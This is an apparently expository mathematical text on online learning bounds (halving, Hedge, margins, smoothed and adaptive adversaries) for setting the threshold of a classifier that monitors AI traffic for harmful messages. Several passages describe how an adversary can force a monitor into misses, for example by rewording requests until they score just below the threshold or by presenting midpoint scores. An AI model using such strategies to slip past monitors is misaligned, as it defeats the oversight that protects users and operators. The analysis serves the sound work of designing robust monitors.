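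The mistake bounds grow when a real monitor updates in batches or retrains its classifier. If the learner updates only after every 1,000 messages, an adversary can exploit each error up to 1,000 times before the correction, and the float32 bound becomes 29,000. If the learner retrains the classifier as well as setting the threshold, there are far more candidate rules. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a threshold, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2⁶⁵⁵⁵² possible settings. Halving then guarantees at most 65,552 mistakes, which is finite but too large to be of much use.

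### Why disagreement costs more than precision

Everything above assumes that some threshold fits every label. Without that assumption, the learner can run Hedge over the n + 1 rules. The earlier upper bound on regret, √(½ T ln N) with N = n + 1, is about 3,200 for a million messages scored in float32. The lower bound from Ben-David and colleagues, √(LT/8) with L = 29, is about 1,900. The other formats compare as follows.

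| Score format | Regret an adversary can force in a million rounds | Hedge's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 610 | 1,100 |
| Two decimals | 870 | 1,500 |
| bfloat16 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| float32 | 1,900 | 3,200 |
| float64 | 2,800 | 4,600 |

Going from a ten-point rating to float64 multiplies the number of scores by more than 10¹⁷, yet Hedge's bound grows only about fourfold. But dropping the assumption of a perfect threshold takes float32 from 15 expected mistakes to a regret of at least 1,900. Coarser scores can't bring regret below the order of √T. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) observes that this is possible only when the class consists of a single rule. An adversary can force a regret of about 350 in a million rounds even when there are only two thresholds to choose from.

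This is because a single label can no longer rule out a threshold. If a perfect threshold exists, one harmless verdict at 0.6 permanently eliminates every threshold at or below 0.6. If none exists, even the best threshold may be wrong about that message, so the learner can't discard a threshold for one error. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has Hedge multiply a rule's weight by e^(−η) for each error, with η = √(8 ln N / T) for N rules and T messages. For float32 and a million messages, one error lowers a threshold's weight by about 1.3%, whereas halving would discard the threshold. A threshold with 100 more errors than a rival still keeps more than a quarter of the rival's weight.

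The adversary exploits this by staying at one score. In float32, the lower bound splits a million rounds into 29 coin-flip blocks of about 34,500 messages each. In each block, the learner makes about 74 more errors than the best threshold. If the labels were consistent, it would make at most one mistake in the same block.

The disputed messages don't need identical scores. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) proves a lower bound of the same form for thresholds on a continuous score, using clusters of distinct points so close together that each cluster lies entirely to one side of every other. For a monitor, this would look like thousands of messages scoring around 0.73, with reviewers' verdicts split about evenly.

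A finer result shows how little disagreement it takes. Let k be the number of errors the best threshold makes. Filmus and colleagues prove that the optimal regret, up to constant factors, is

$$\sqrt{kL}+L.$$

The first term comes from disagreement between the best threshold and the labels, and the second from finite precision. They are equal at k = L, so for float32 the first term is larger once the best threshold has made more than about 29 errors. In a million messages that is an error rate of 0.003%, and human review is unlikely to be that consistent. If the best threshold errs on 1% of the messages, the first term is about 540.

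Randomization matters much more here than it did in the table of mistake counts. Filmus and colleagues also show that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make about 2k errors. With k = 10,000, that's about 20,000 errors, compared with roughly 10,500 for a good randomized learner if the unknown constant is close to one.

*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) studies the setting where the learner sees the scores in advance, which hardly helps either. Halving makes at most 19 mistakes on a million known scores if the labels are consistent with some threshold, even when the scores come from a continuum. With arbitrary labels, Hedge's regret bound is still about 2,600.

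But these are worst cases for the labels as well as the scores. If a reviewer errs independently on 10% of messages and some threshold classifies every message correctly, the bound from Ben-David and colleagues for random labelling errors limits expected mistakes to about 52 in float32, measured against the correct labels. Random reviewer errors therefore do far less damage than disagreement concentrated on scores where the learner is still undecided.

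Hedge's bound also assumes that the operator knows T. If the operator doesn't, a version that lowers η over the rounds has a regret of at most √(T ln N), or about 4,600 for float32. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* reports that Hedge's bound is the best possible, in the limit of many rules and rounds, when the rules' errors are unrelated. Neighbouring thresholds disagree on only one score, so their errors are related, and that result doesn't settle whether another learner could get closer to 1,900.

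### Leaving a gap around the threshold

Finite precision limits mistakes because it stops the adversary from cutting the interval of thresholds forever, and a *margin* does the same. Suppose a perfect threshold θ* exists between 0 and 1 and no message scores within γ of it. The halfway learner tracks the gap between the highest harmless score and the lowest harmful score, and each mistake at least halves that gap. The gap starts at 1 and never shrinks below γ, because θ* lies inside it and, once it has shrunk, at least one end is the score of a real message. So the learner makes at most log₂(1/γ) mistakes, without needing to know γ.

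That means at most six mistakes for γ = 0.01 and at most 19 for γ = 0.000001. An adversary can force nearly as many by playing midpoints until the interval is about 2γ wide, which gives five mistakes at γ = 0.01. The 150 misses in float32 fit the same formula because the smallest positive float32 number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹.

This is consistent with the infinite Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues explain the margin by treating each rule as undefined near its own threshold. A path in a Littlestone tree then counts only if a single rule is defined at every score on it, and the midpoint tree has no such paths once its scores are closer together than the margin allows.

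They contrast logarithmic bounds like this one with the older guarantee for the Perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts a linear rule after each error. The Perceptron's mistake bound grows like 1/γ², so at γ = 0.01 it is 10,000, compared with six for the logarithmic bound.

The comparison is less one-sided when the learner also trains the score. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers verifiers that read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, and point to the first faulty step. For linear verifiers with a margin γ, on inputs of length at most R, it obtains a Littlestone dimension of order R²/γ², regardless of the number of weights, d. The logarithmic alternative is of order d·log(R/γ). For a probe with 4,096 weights, a margin of 0.05 and activation vectors of length at most 1, the Perceptron makes at most 400 mistakes, while the logarithmic bound is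 in the thousands. However, Montasser and colleagues point out that lengths typically grow like √d. At length 64 (√4,096), the Perceptron's bound is about 1.6 million, and the logarithmic one is around 30,000 up to a constant.

A margin can also help in the agnostic case. Montasser and colleagues round every input to a nearby point on a grid and run Hedge on the grid. With γ = 0.01, a grid of 50 scores is enough and has 51 threshold rules, so the regret over a million messages is at most about 1,400, even for a continuous score and arbitrary labels. However, this regret is measured against a benchmark that counts an error for every message scoring within γ of the threshold, even if the threshold classifies it correctly. If 3% of traffic falls in that band, the benchmark may include 30,000 errors that the threshold never made. A smaller γ narrows the band and raises the regret only slightly,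 and the paper notes that a learner can adapt to the best γ with very little extra regret.

Rounding the scores automatically gives a monitor a margin. For example, with two-decimal scores, a threshold of 0.655 is at least 0.005 away from every possible score. A wider margin is plausible if the classifier scores almost every message close to 0 or 1 and the few in between are accidents. To check for one, an operator can look in the log of reviewed messages for an empty band of scores, with all the harmful messages above it and all the harmless ones below. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap, there is no margin of any width.

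An empty band around the threshold in past traffic predicts future traffic only if the messages keep coming from the same source. Someone who rewords a harmful request until it passes will stop at the first version that scores below the threshold, and that version may well score only just below it. If a monitor faces such users, messages are likely to collect in that band.

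## Noise on the score in one dimension

The midpoint adversary needs increasingly fine control of the score each round. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, attribute the unlimited mistakes to this "infinite resolution" and argue that no real opponent has it. In their model, the adversary still chooses the worst score it can find, but random noise shifts the score before the learner's error is counted. Regret then grows more slowly than the number of messages, even if the noise is far too small to notice.

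Rakhlin and colleagues credit the idea to Posner and Kulkarni (1993), in *On-line learning of functions of bounded variation under various sampling schemes*. A function has bounded variation if its total rise and fall is limited, so a threshold rule, which jumps once, qualifies. Posner and Kulkarni showed that an adversary who chooses each sample exactly can force a unit error at every step. If the sample is instead drawn uniformly from within δ of the adversary's choice, some learner's total error over n steps grows only like √n, up to a logarithmic factor. Their result assumes that a function in the class produces the labels, while Rakhlin and colleagues allow arbitrary labels.

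### The noise model

In each round the adversary picks a label and a score z between 0 and 1. A random draw s, uniform between −γ/2 and γ/2, then shifts the score to z + s. The adversary sees the shifted score before its next move, so it can adapt to earlier rounds, but it can't predict the next draw. In the original protocol the learner commits to a threshold before it sees the score. The bounds also hold for a monitor that sees the score first, since the extra information can only help.

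Regret counts errors on the shifted scores, both for the learner and for the best threshold, so noise can make a perfect threshold inaccurate without changing the regret bound. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the adversary alternates between harmless messages at 0.59 and harmful ones at 0.61. Before noise is added, a threshold of 0.60 makes no errors. After it, the harmless scores spread from 0.54 to 0.64 and the harmful ones from 0.56 to 0.66. Even the best threshold then gets about 40% of the messages wrong, and low regret only means that the learner does little worse.

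### Why a finite grid of thresholds is enough

Hedge needs a finite list of rules. Without noise, no finite list of thresholds is enough, because the adversary can keep choosing scores that fall between two neighbours on the list. When noise is added to the scores, a fine enough grid almost certainly contains a threshold that makes as few mistakes as the best threshold overall.

Suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into Tᵃ equal bins, where a is at least 3. Whatever z the adversary picks, the shifted score is uniform over an interval of width γ, so the probability that it lands in any given bin is at most 1/(γTᵃ). Earlier scores occupy fewer than T bins. The probability that a new score lands in an occupied bin is therefore at most T/(γTᵃ), and the probability that this happens at least once in T rounds is at most 1/(γTᵃ⁻²).

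If no two scores share a bin, then the bin containing any threshold θ has at most one score in it. If that score is at or above θ, we can move θ down to the bin's left edge. Otherwise we can move it up to the right edge. No score changes sides, so the edge makes the same decisions as θ on all T messages. The best edge is therefore as good as the best threshold on the whole continuum.

The remaining step is to bound the regret against finitely many thresholds, which Rakhlin and colleagues do with a general theorem. Suppose a coin toss gives each message a sign, +1 or −1, and each threshold's sum is the total of the signs of the messages it gets wrong. The regret is at most twice the expected value of the largest sum over all thresholds.

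For a single threshold, the sum reaches ε with probability at most e^(−ε²/2T), and for Tᵃ thresholds the probability is at most Tᵃ times that. They set ε = √(2(a+1)T ln T), which makes the contribution of larger sums at most 1. They then choose a so that Tᵃ = T³/γ, which limits the contribution of shared bins to 1 as well. Their final bound is

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2+\sqrt{2T\left(4\ln T+\ln\tfrac1\gamma\right)}.$$

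For a million messages this is about 11,760 at γ = 10⁻⁶ and about 12,880 at γ = 10⁻¹².

The proof in the full version of *Online Learning* (2011) drops the factor of two from the coin-toss theorem in its last step, and restoring it would double these figures. The stated bound is still correct, because a more direct route gives a smaller one. The full version mentions that Hedge, run on the grid, also works. With T³/γ thresholds, its regret is at most

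$$1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\left(3\ln T+\ln\tfrac1\gamma\right)},$$

up to a negligible correction for the ends of the grid. That is about 5,260 at γ = 10⁻⁶ and 5,880 at γ = 10⁻¹².

On a line, the learner can run this algorithm with at most T + 1 stored weights, although Rakhlin and colleagues describe it as computationally infeasible and the grid has 10²⁴ thresholds at γ = 10⁻⁶. All thresholds between the same two adjacent past scores have made the same errors and so have the same weight. The learner can therefore store one weight for each such group, together with the number of grid points in it.

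### How little noise is needed

The bound depends only on ln(1/γ), essentially the number of digits that the adversary controls, although Rakhlin and colleagues note that noise resembles a margin, which would suggest a dependence on 1/γ. Each round of the midpoint strategy uses up one binary digit of the score. The adversary has about 20 reliable digits when the noise has width 10⁻⁶, and about 40 when it has width 10⁻¹². Even at γ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the stated bound for a million messages is about 23,900, or 2.4% of them.

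They conclude that noise "exponentially small" in T is enough to make thresholds learnable, and therefore call the Littlestone dimension brittle. That conclusion needs a qualification, because the bound is sublinear only if ln(1/γ) grows more slowly than T. Noise of width e^(−√T) meets this condition and gives regret of order T^(3/4). Noise of width 2⁻ᵀ is too small, because it leaves the adversary about T digits, enough to play the coin-toss version of the midpoint strategy in nearly every round and force a regret close to T/2.

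Noise is also a weaker assumption than a true margin, which bounds the total number of mistakes however long the sequence runs. With noise, scores can still fall arbitrarily close to the threshold, but they rarely do.

### From noise to bounded density

This model belongs to *smoothed analysis*, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case. In their version, an adversary picks an input and random noise perturbs it slightly. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) uses a more general formulation, in which the adversary picks a probability distribution that isn't too concentrated and the input is drawn from it.

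The condition on the distribution has a single parameter σ, between 0 and 1. A distribution P is *σ-smooth* with respect to a *base measure* μ, a fixed reference distribution, if for every set A of scores

$$P(A)\;\le\;\frac{\mu(A)}{\sigma}.$$

Haghtalab and colleagues take μ to be uniform. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) allows any μ that stays the same in every round. A smaller σ makes the adversary stronger. At σ = 1 it must draw every score from μ, so the scores are independent. At σ = 0.01 with a uniform μ, it can put all its probability on an interval of width 0.01, but not on a narrower one.

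Additive noise is a special case of a σ-smooth adversary. A uniform draw over an interval of width γ has density 1/γ. The shifted scores range over an interval of length 1 + γ, so σ is γ/(1 + γ), or about γ when the noise is small. Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ has density at most 0.4/τ, so in the bounds below it corresponds to a σ of about 2.5τ. A σ-smooth adversary can also choose distributions that additive noise can't produce, such as one that splits its probability among several short intervals on both sides of the learner's threshold.

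It helps that the score is a single number, because σ shrinks exponentially with dimension. Block and Simchowitz (2022), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions*, point out that noise of radius ε on a vector of d numbers gives σ = εᵈ. With ε = 0.01 and ten dimensions, σ is 10⁻²⁰. A bound that grows like log(1/σ) is still usable at that value, but one that grows like 1/σ is useless.

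### Counting mistakes when a threshold fits

If some threshold agrees with every label, smoothness reduces the number of mistakes much further. Haghtalab and colleagues explain that a smoothed adversary "effectively has bounded precision", because it can't reliably hit the learner's region of uncertainty once that region is narrower than σ.

Consider the halfway learner again. Let w be the width of the gap between the highest harmless and the lowest harmful score, which starts at 1, and let each score come from a distribution that is σ-smooth with respect to the uniform distribution. The bound on mistakes follows from three facts:

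- The learner errs only on a score inside the gap. By smoothness, a score lands there with probability at most w/σ, whatever has happened before.
- Each mistake at least halves the gap. If the learner flags a harmless message, the score was at or above the midpoint and becomes the new lower end. If it passes a harmful one, the score was below the midpoint and becomes the new upper end.
- Once w is at most σ/T, the chance of a mistake in any round is at most 1/T, so the learner expects at most one more in all the remaining rounds.

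It takes at most log₂(T/σ) + 1 mistakes to bring the gap down to σ/T. The expected total is therefore at most

$$\log_2\frac{T}{\sigma}+2.$$

For T = 10⁶ and σ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 42 mistakes in a million messages. The bound holds even if the adversary is adaptive, because the first fact holds in each round given the entire history. For classes richer than thresholds, adaptivity makes the proof harder, and it needs a coupling argument.

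log₂(T/σ) is the sum of log₂(1/σ) and log₂ T. The first term comes from the rounds when the gap is wider than σ and the adversary can make every score land inside it, which accounts for about 20 mistakes at σ = 10⁻⁶. The second comes from the rounds after that. The adversary can hit a gap of width σ/2 at most half the time and a gap of width σ/4 at most a quarter of the time, so the expected wait for the next mistake at least doubles after each one, which allows about 20 more mistakes in a million rounds.

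The learner does not make many more mistakes in an unlucky run. If the cutoff for the gap is σ/(100T) instead of σ/T, the chance of any mistake after the gap falls below the cutoff is at most 1%, so with 99% probability the learner makes at most 47 mistakes. Block and Simchowitz prove a more general lemma for any learner whose probability of error shrinks by a constant factor with each mistake. For thresholds, it gives a bound of about 196 mistakes in the same case. They describe the result as the first for thresholds that is logarithmic in both T and 1/σ.

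The number of mistakes depends heavily on which threshold the learner chooses inside the gap. Block and Simchowitz show that a learner that merely fits the labels so far can make on the order of 1/σ mistakes. For example, suppose the learner flags everything above the highest harmless score so far. An adversary can draw each score from the band of width σ just above that point and label it harmless. Every draw is then a false alarm and raises the highest harmless score by only σ/2 on average. With σ = 10⁻⁶, the learner makes a million false alarms in a million rounds, and its threshold rises only to about 0.5.

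That learner never misses a harmful message, however, and a safety monitor might accept extra false alarms to make misses rarer. The monitor could put its threshold 1% of the way up the gap instead of halfway. A miss then shrinks the gap to at most 1% of its width, while a false alarm may shrink it by only 1%. Shrinking the gap from a width of 1 to σ/T = 10⁻¹² takes six cuts by a factor of 100, so the expected number of misses is at most eight, but there may be up to about 2,750 false alarms. The halfway learner makes at most about 42 errors, but all of them could be misses.

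All these counts assume that a single threshold fits the labels *after* the noise. That is plausible if the noise affects the message itself, for example because a user can't fully control its wording, and the reviewer judges the message that arrives. If the noise comes from the scoring, the same harmful message may score above the threshold one day and below it the next. No threshold then fits all the labels, and only the regret bounds apply.

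### The bounds still grow with T

Smoothness doesn't restore a mistake bound in Littlestone's sense. The expected number of mistakes has a finite upper bound for each T, but that bound rises by one whenever T doubles.

Mistakes keep accumulating even against the weakest adversary (σ = 1), so the growth with T isn't a weakness of the proof. Suppose the true threshold and all the scores are independent uniform draws. After n messages, the gap around the true threshold has an expected width of 2/(n + 2). When a new score lands in the gap, the best possible guess is wrong a quarter of the time on average. Over a million messages, this adds up to about 6.7 expected mistakes, and every tenfold increase in T adds about 1.2.

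When no threshold is perfect, regret grows much faster, roughly like √T, though the average per message still tends to zero. At γ = 10⁻⁶, the regret bound from Rakhlin and colleagues is about 10% of messages for T = 10⁴, 1.2% for T = 10⁶ and 0.13% for T = 10⁸. For fewer than about 300 messages, the bound exceeds the T/2 that a learner can guarantee by tossing a coin.

### Precision and smoothness

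Finite precision and smoothness limit the adversary in almost the same way. Suppose a score can take only n values and the base measure gives each probability 1/n. Any distribution gives a value probability at most 1, which is n times its base probability. Every distribution on the n values is therefore 1/n-smooth, even one that always produces the same score. In the bounds, n plays the same role as 1/σ.

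Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1/σ pieces of length σ. A uniform draw from any one piece is σ-smooth. If the adversary uses only such draws and labels each piece as a whole, the learner faces the worst-case problem on 1/σ distinct scores, so the earlier lower bound of √(LT/8) applies, with L about log₂(1/σ). Uniform noise of width γ produces exactly these draws, so the lower bound also holds for the noise model.

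For a million messages, the bounds compare as follows. The first column gives σ, or equivalently the width of the noise.

| σ or γ | Expected mistakes if a threshold fits, at most | Regret an adversary can force | Regret of Hedge on the grid, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 29 | 870 | 4,800 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 42 | 1,540 | 5,260 |
| 10⁻¹² | 62 | 2,210 | 5,880 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 354 | 6,440 | 11,660 |

The match is only approximate. For float32 scores, σ is about 10⁻⁹ and the smoothed bound allows about 52 mistakes, compared with 29 in the earlier count. The smoothed bound is larger because it includes a term for T. Scores on a continuum can always land in the remaining gap, whereas mistakes on a finite list of scores stop once the gap contains none of them.

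An operator could also create smoothness by adding random noise to every score, but rounding works better. The regret bound is about 4,800 with noise of width 0.01 and about 1,500 with scores rounded to two decimals. Both methods reduce accuracy near the threshold.

The equivalence holds only if the learner knows the base measure μ, because otherwise it can't tell where to divide the gap. The halfway learner uses the midpoint because μ is uniform. For another known μ, such as the distribution of past traffic, it can choose the point that divides the gap's probability under μ as evenly as possible, and much the same argument applies.

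*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block et al., 2022) gives an example with thresholds that shows how much knowing μ matters. Suppose the adversary flips all its coins in advance, which fixes the T midpoints it will present, and let μ give each of these scores probability 1/T. The sequence is then 1/T-smooth, and some threshold fits every label, but any learner that doesn't know μ makes T/2 mistakes in expectation. For T = 10⁶ and σ = 10⁻⁶, that is 500,000 mistakes instead of about 42.

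Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, proves a similar result for any σ. An adversary can force at least T/24 expected mistakes on a realizable sequence when T is at most of order 1/σ. Learning is possible for longer sequences. Voitovych and colleagues give an algorithm that doesn't need to know μ or σ, and its regret for thresholds is of order √(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors. At σ = 10⁻⁶, this regret bound guarantees nothing for a million messages, but for 10¹⁰ messages it is about 1% of the total.

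Adding noise to a score between 0 and 1 avoids this difficulty, because the noisy scores are smooth with respect to the uniform distribution regardless of the traffic. The difficulty remains if an operator assumes only that the scores are smooth with respect to some unknown distribution.

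## Adaptive adversaries with bounded density

An adaptive adversary can choose each σ-smooth distribution after seeing every earlier score, label and decision. If some threshold fits all the labels, this freedom doesn't hurt the halfway learner, because the learner can err only in a gap fixed by the earlier rounds.

Without a perfect threshold, no such gap exists in advance, and the best threshold in hindsight depends on all the draws, including the last one. If the learner uses only a grid of thresholds, the best threshold may do better than any on the grid by separating scores that fall between two neighbouring grid points. Smoothness keeps the expected number of such scores small for any given pair of neighbours. But the best threshold may lie where scores happened to pile up, so the analysis requires a bound that holds for every pair at once.

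An oblivious adversary's draws are independent, so such a bound follows from standard theory. An adaptive adversary can aim later draws at the places where earlier ones landed, so its draws need not be independent. Haghtalab and colleagues identify proving this bound as the only step in the older proofs that needs an oblivious adversary.

### Running Hedge on a grid

For thresholds, the algorithm is simple. Take the uniform distribution as the base measure, place T/σ evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, and run Hedge on them. The best threshold lies in some cell between two neighbouring grid points. Moving it to the edge of the cell changes its decisions only on scores inside that cell, so

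$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln\tfrac{T}{\sigma}}\;+\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of scores in the fullest cell}\big].$$

For T = 10⁶ and σ = 10⁻⁶, the grid has 10¹² thresholds and the first term is about 3,700.

The second term is tiny. Each cell has width σ/T, so by smoothness a new score lands in a given cell with probability at most 1/T, whatever happened before. The chance that a given cell receives scores in m particular rounds is therefore at most 1/Tᵐ. There are at most Tᵐ/m! ways to choose the rounds, so the chance that the cell receives m or more scores is at most 1/m!. Even with 10¹² cells, the chance that any cell receives 16 or more scores is below 5%, and the expected number in the fullest cell is below 15. The total regret is at most about 3,730.

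This bound is lower than the earlier 5,260 for noisy scores because letting a few scores share a cell adds almost nothing to it and shortens the list of thresholds.

The learner needs a value of σ to build the grid, but guessing too low increases the main term only slightly. If the operator sets σ a thousand times too small, the main term rises from about 3,700 to about 4,150.

### The coupling argument

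This count of cells relies on thresholds having a short list of small intervals that covers every possible disagreement between a threshold and its nearest grid point. Haghtalab and colleagues note that the best earlier bounds against adaptive adversaries needed a finite list of this kind, and that some classes of small VC dimension have none. They solve this with a *coupling*, which generates two random sequences together so that one can be used in place of the other. Here the sequences are the adversary's scores and a much longer list of independent uniform scores.

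In its simplest form, the coupling generates the score for round t as follows:

1. Draw k = (2/σ) ln T independent candidates from the uniform distribution, ignoring everything that has happened so far.
2. Look up the density p_t that the adversary has chosen for this round, and accept each candidate z with probability σ·p_t(z). Smoothness means that p_t is at most 1/σ, so this probability never exceeds 1.
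3. If at least one candidate passes, pick one of the accepted candidates at random as the adversary's score.
4. If none passes, draw the score directly from p_t.

Step 2 is *rejection sampling*, a method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. An accepted candidate has distribution p_t because each candidate is accepted with probability proportional to p_t. For example, suppose σ = 1/2 and the adversary wants a uniform score between 0.5 and 1. The coupling then accepts only the candidates above 0.5. If the candidates are 0.21, 0.83, 0.47 and 0.66, the score is 0.83 or 0.66 with equal probability.

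Each candidate passes with probability σ, so all k candidates in a round fail with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ e^(−σk) = 1/T². The probability that this happens in any of the T rounds is at most 1/T. Otherwise, every score the adversary presents is among the kT candidates, which are independent and uniform even though the adversary's choice among them may depend on the whole history.

The learner never carries out this procedure, which serves only to analyse the adversary. Adding scores never reduces the number in any region, so a bound on how many candidates fall in a region also bounds how many of the adversary's scores do. For T = 10⁶ and σ = 10⁻⁶, there are about 28 million candidates per round and 2.8 × 10¹³ in total, or about 28 per cell of the grid. The fullest cell contains fewer than 80 on average, which gives a regret of about 3,800. For thresholds, the coupling therefore gives a slightly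 worse bound than counting cells directly, but it also works for classes with no list of cells.

Haghtalab and colleagues first prove the result for an adversary that picks uniformly from a set containing at least a fraction σ of a finite domain. They then extend it by showing that every σ-smooth distribution is a mixture of such uniform distributions. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* gives a shorter proof that covers any base measure.

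### The bound for any VC class

For a general class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues replace the grid with a *cover*, a finite list of rules such that every rule in the class agrees with some listed rule except on a set of base probability at most ε. A cover never needs more than (41/ε)ᵈ rules. Running Hedge on it and using the coupling to bound the disagreements gives an expected regret of order

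$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}}\;+\;d\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma},$$

up to factors that grow like ln ln(T/(dσ)). This settled a question that Rakhlin and colleagues had left open in 2011, whether finite VC dimension is enough for learning against an adaptive smoothed adversary.

The bound is close to the best possible. For every d and σ with dσ ≤ 1, Haghtalab and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension d for which some adversary forces a regret of order √(dT·log(1/(dσ))). The class consists of d separate copies of the threshold problem, as in a monitor with a different threshold for each of ten topics. Over a million messages with σ = 10⁻⁶, an adversary can force a regret of about 4,500 on this monitor, and Hedge on ten grids guarantees a regret of at most about 12,000.

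The adversary in the lower bound doesn't need to react to the learner, so adapting can raise the regret an adversary can force only by logarithmic factors. The next table compares the three ways scores can arise. Its general formulas leave out constants and factors logarithmic in T. The last column gives the range between the regret an adversary can force and the regret a learner can guarantee.

| How the scores arise | Regret for a general class | One threshold, a million messages |
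|---|---|---|
| Worst case, continuous scores | √(LT), with L the Littlestone dimension | 500,000 |
| Adaptive and σ-smooth, σ = 10⁻⁶ | √(dT·log(1/σ)) | 1,540 to 3,730 |
| Independent uniform draws | √(dT) | 800 to 2,640 |

The figure of 800 comes from labelling independent scores by coin toss. Any learner then expects 500,000 errors, while the best threshold in hindsight makes about √(2T/π) ≈ 800 fewer. Most of the regret in the smoothed case is therefore due to arbitrary labels. Letting the adversary concentrate its scores a millionfold raises the guaranteed bound by less than half.

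### Fast algorithms

Hedge maintains a weight for each rule on its list. Grouping the rules keeps this manageable for a single threshold, but a linear probe with 4,096 coefficients has no such shortcut, and its cover would contain more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ rules.

Researchers have therefore looked for learners that use an *empirical risk minimization oracle*, a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns the rule with the fewest errors on them. Ordinary training does roughly this. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a learner that calls the oracle once per round. Before each call, the learner adds a random number of invented examples to the real history, drawing their inputs from the base measure and choosing their labels at random. These examples keep the chosen rule from changing too predictably. The learner's regret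 is of order √(dT·σ^(−1/2)), which grows as a power of 1/σ rather than logarithmically. For d = 1, T = 10⁶ and σ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 32,000 before constants and logarithms, compared with 3,700 for Hedge.

Part of this loss is unavoidable for some classes. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues prove that a learner whose running time is well below √(d/σ) has regret of at least order √(T·(d/σ)^(1/2)). *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* shows that a learner that must commit to a rule before seeing the next input needs time of order σ^(−1/2), even with a perfect oracle, although the number of examples it needs grows only like log(1/σ). The value of σ^(−1/2) is 1,000 at σ = 10⁻⁶, but 10¹⁰ at σ = 10⁻²⁰, the earlier figure for noise on a ten-dimensional input.

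The loss may be much smaller when inputs are drawn independently. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) reports that Buzaglo and Hazan have found an oracle-based learner for this case, with arbitrary labels, whose regret is of order √(dT) times a power of log T.

### Distributions without a density limit

Some natural kinds of noise aren't σ-smooth for any σ. For example, the base measure for a classifier's raw score, before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, might be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the adversary picks a nonzero mean and the score is that mean plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, the ratio of the adversary's density to the base density grows without limit in one tail.

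In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) limit the average of a function of the ratio, such as its square, instead of the largest ratio. In the example, if the adversary moves the mean to 2, the average of the squared ratio under the base measure is only about 55. Rejection sampling can't reproduce such a distribution exactly, but it can come close by ignoring the places where the ratio is extremely high. Block and Polyanskiy work out how many candidates this takes and use the result to extend the regret bounds for smoothed adversaries.

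Suppose the average squared ratio is at most B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an interval of base probability w then has probability at most √(Bw) under the adversary's distribution. In a grid of BT² cells with equal base probability, each cell therefore has probability at most 1/T under that distribution, as before, and Hedge's regret for thresholds is at most about √(½ T ln(BT²)). With B = 55 and a million messages, this bound is about 4,000.

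The number of candidates needed to get within ε of the adversary's distribution depends on which average is bounded. If the average squared ratio is bounded, the number is proportional to 1/ε. If the bound is on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio under the adversary's distribution, the number can grow exponentially in 1/ε. With this bound, the grid method gives a regret of order T^(2/3) for thresholds.

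It isn't enough to limit total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the limit is 0.1, the adversary can draw from the base measure 90% of the time and present an exact midpoint the rest of the time. Labeling each midpoint by a coin toss then forces about 50,000 errors in a million rounds, even though some threshold fits every label.

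### When the base measure is unknown

The grid works only if its cells have small probability under the base measure μ, so a learner that doesn't know μ can't build it. The earlier lower bounds for such a learner covered sequences of up to about 1/σ messages, but on longer sequences regret also grows with a power of 1/σ, not just with its logarithm.

*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* proves this with thresholds. For one threshold and T above 4(1 − σ)/σ, an adversary can force at least

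$$\frac{1}{12}\sqrt{\frac{T(1-\sigma)}{\sigma}}$$

expected mistakes, even though a perfect threshold exists. The adversary hides the midpoint strategy inside ordinary traffic. With σ = 0.01 and a million messages, about 99% of the messages score 0 and are harmless. The other 1% present the next midpoint, with a label that the learner can only guess. The base measure gives probability 0.01 to the score 0 and spreads the rest evenly over the roughly 10,000 midpoints that the adversary will use. No score is then more than 100 times as likely as under μ, so the sequence is 0.01-smooth. The formula guarantees about 830 mistakes, and this particular sequence causes about 5,000. A learner that knew μ would make at most about 30.

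The simplest learner that doesn't need μ chooses any rule with the fewest errors so far. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, prove that its total error is of order √(dT)/σ, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the average label for each input follows one fixed rule in the class, which for thresholds and yes-or-no labels means that some threshold makes no errors. The bound is sublinear, but its constants are so large that it exceeds a million for a million messages.

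The learner's choice among equally good thresholds can also cause many mistakes, even when μ is uniform. This happened earlier with the learner that flags everything above the highest harmless score. Block and colleagues describe a stronger attack on that learner. The adversary draws scores from a window of width σ and moves the window up only slightly after each false alarm. With σ = 0.01, a million messages and steps of about 0.0001, the learner makes at least about 5,000 false alarms, compared with at most 29 errors for the halfway learner.

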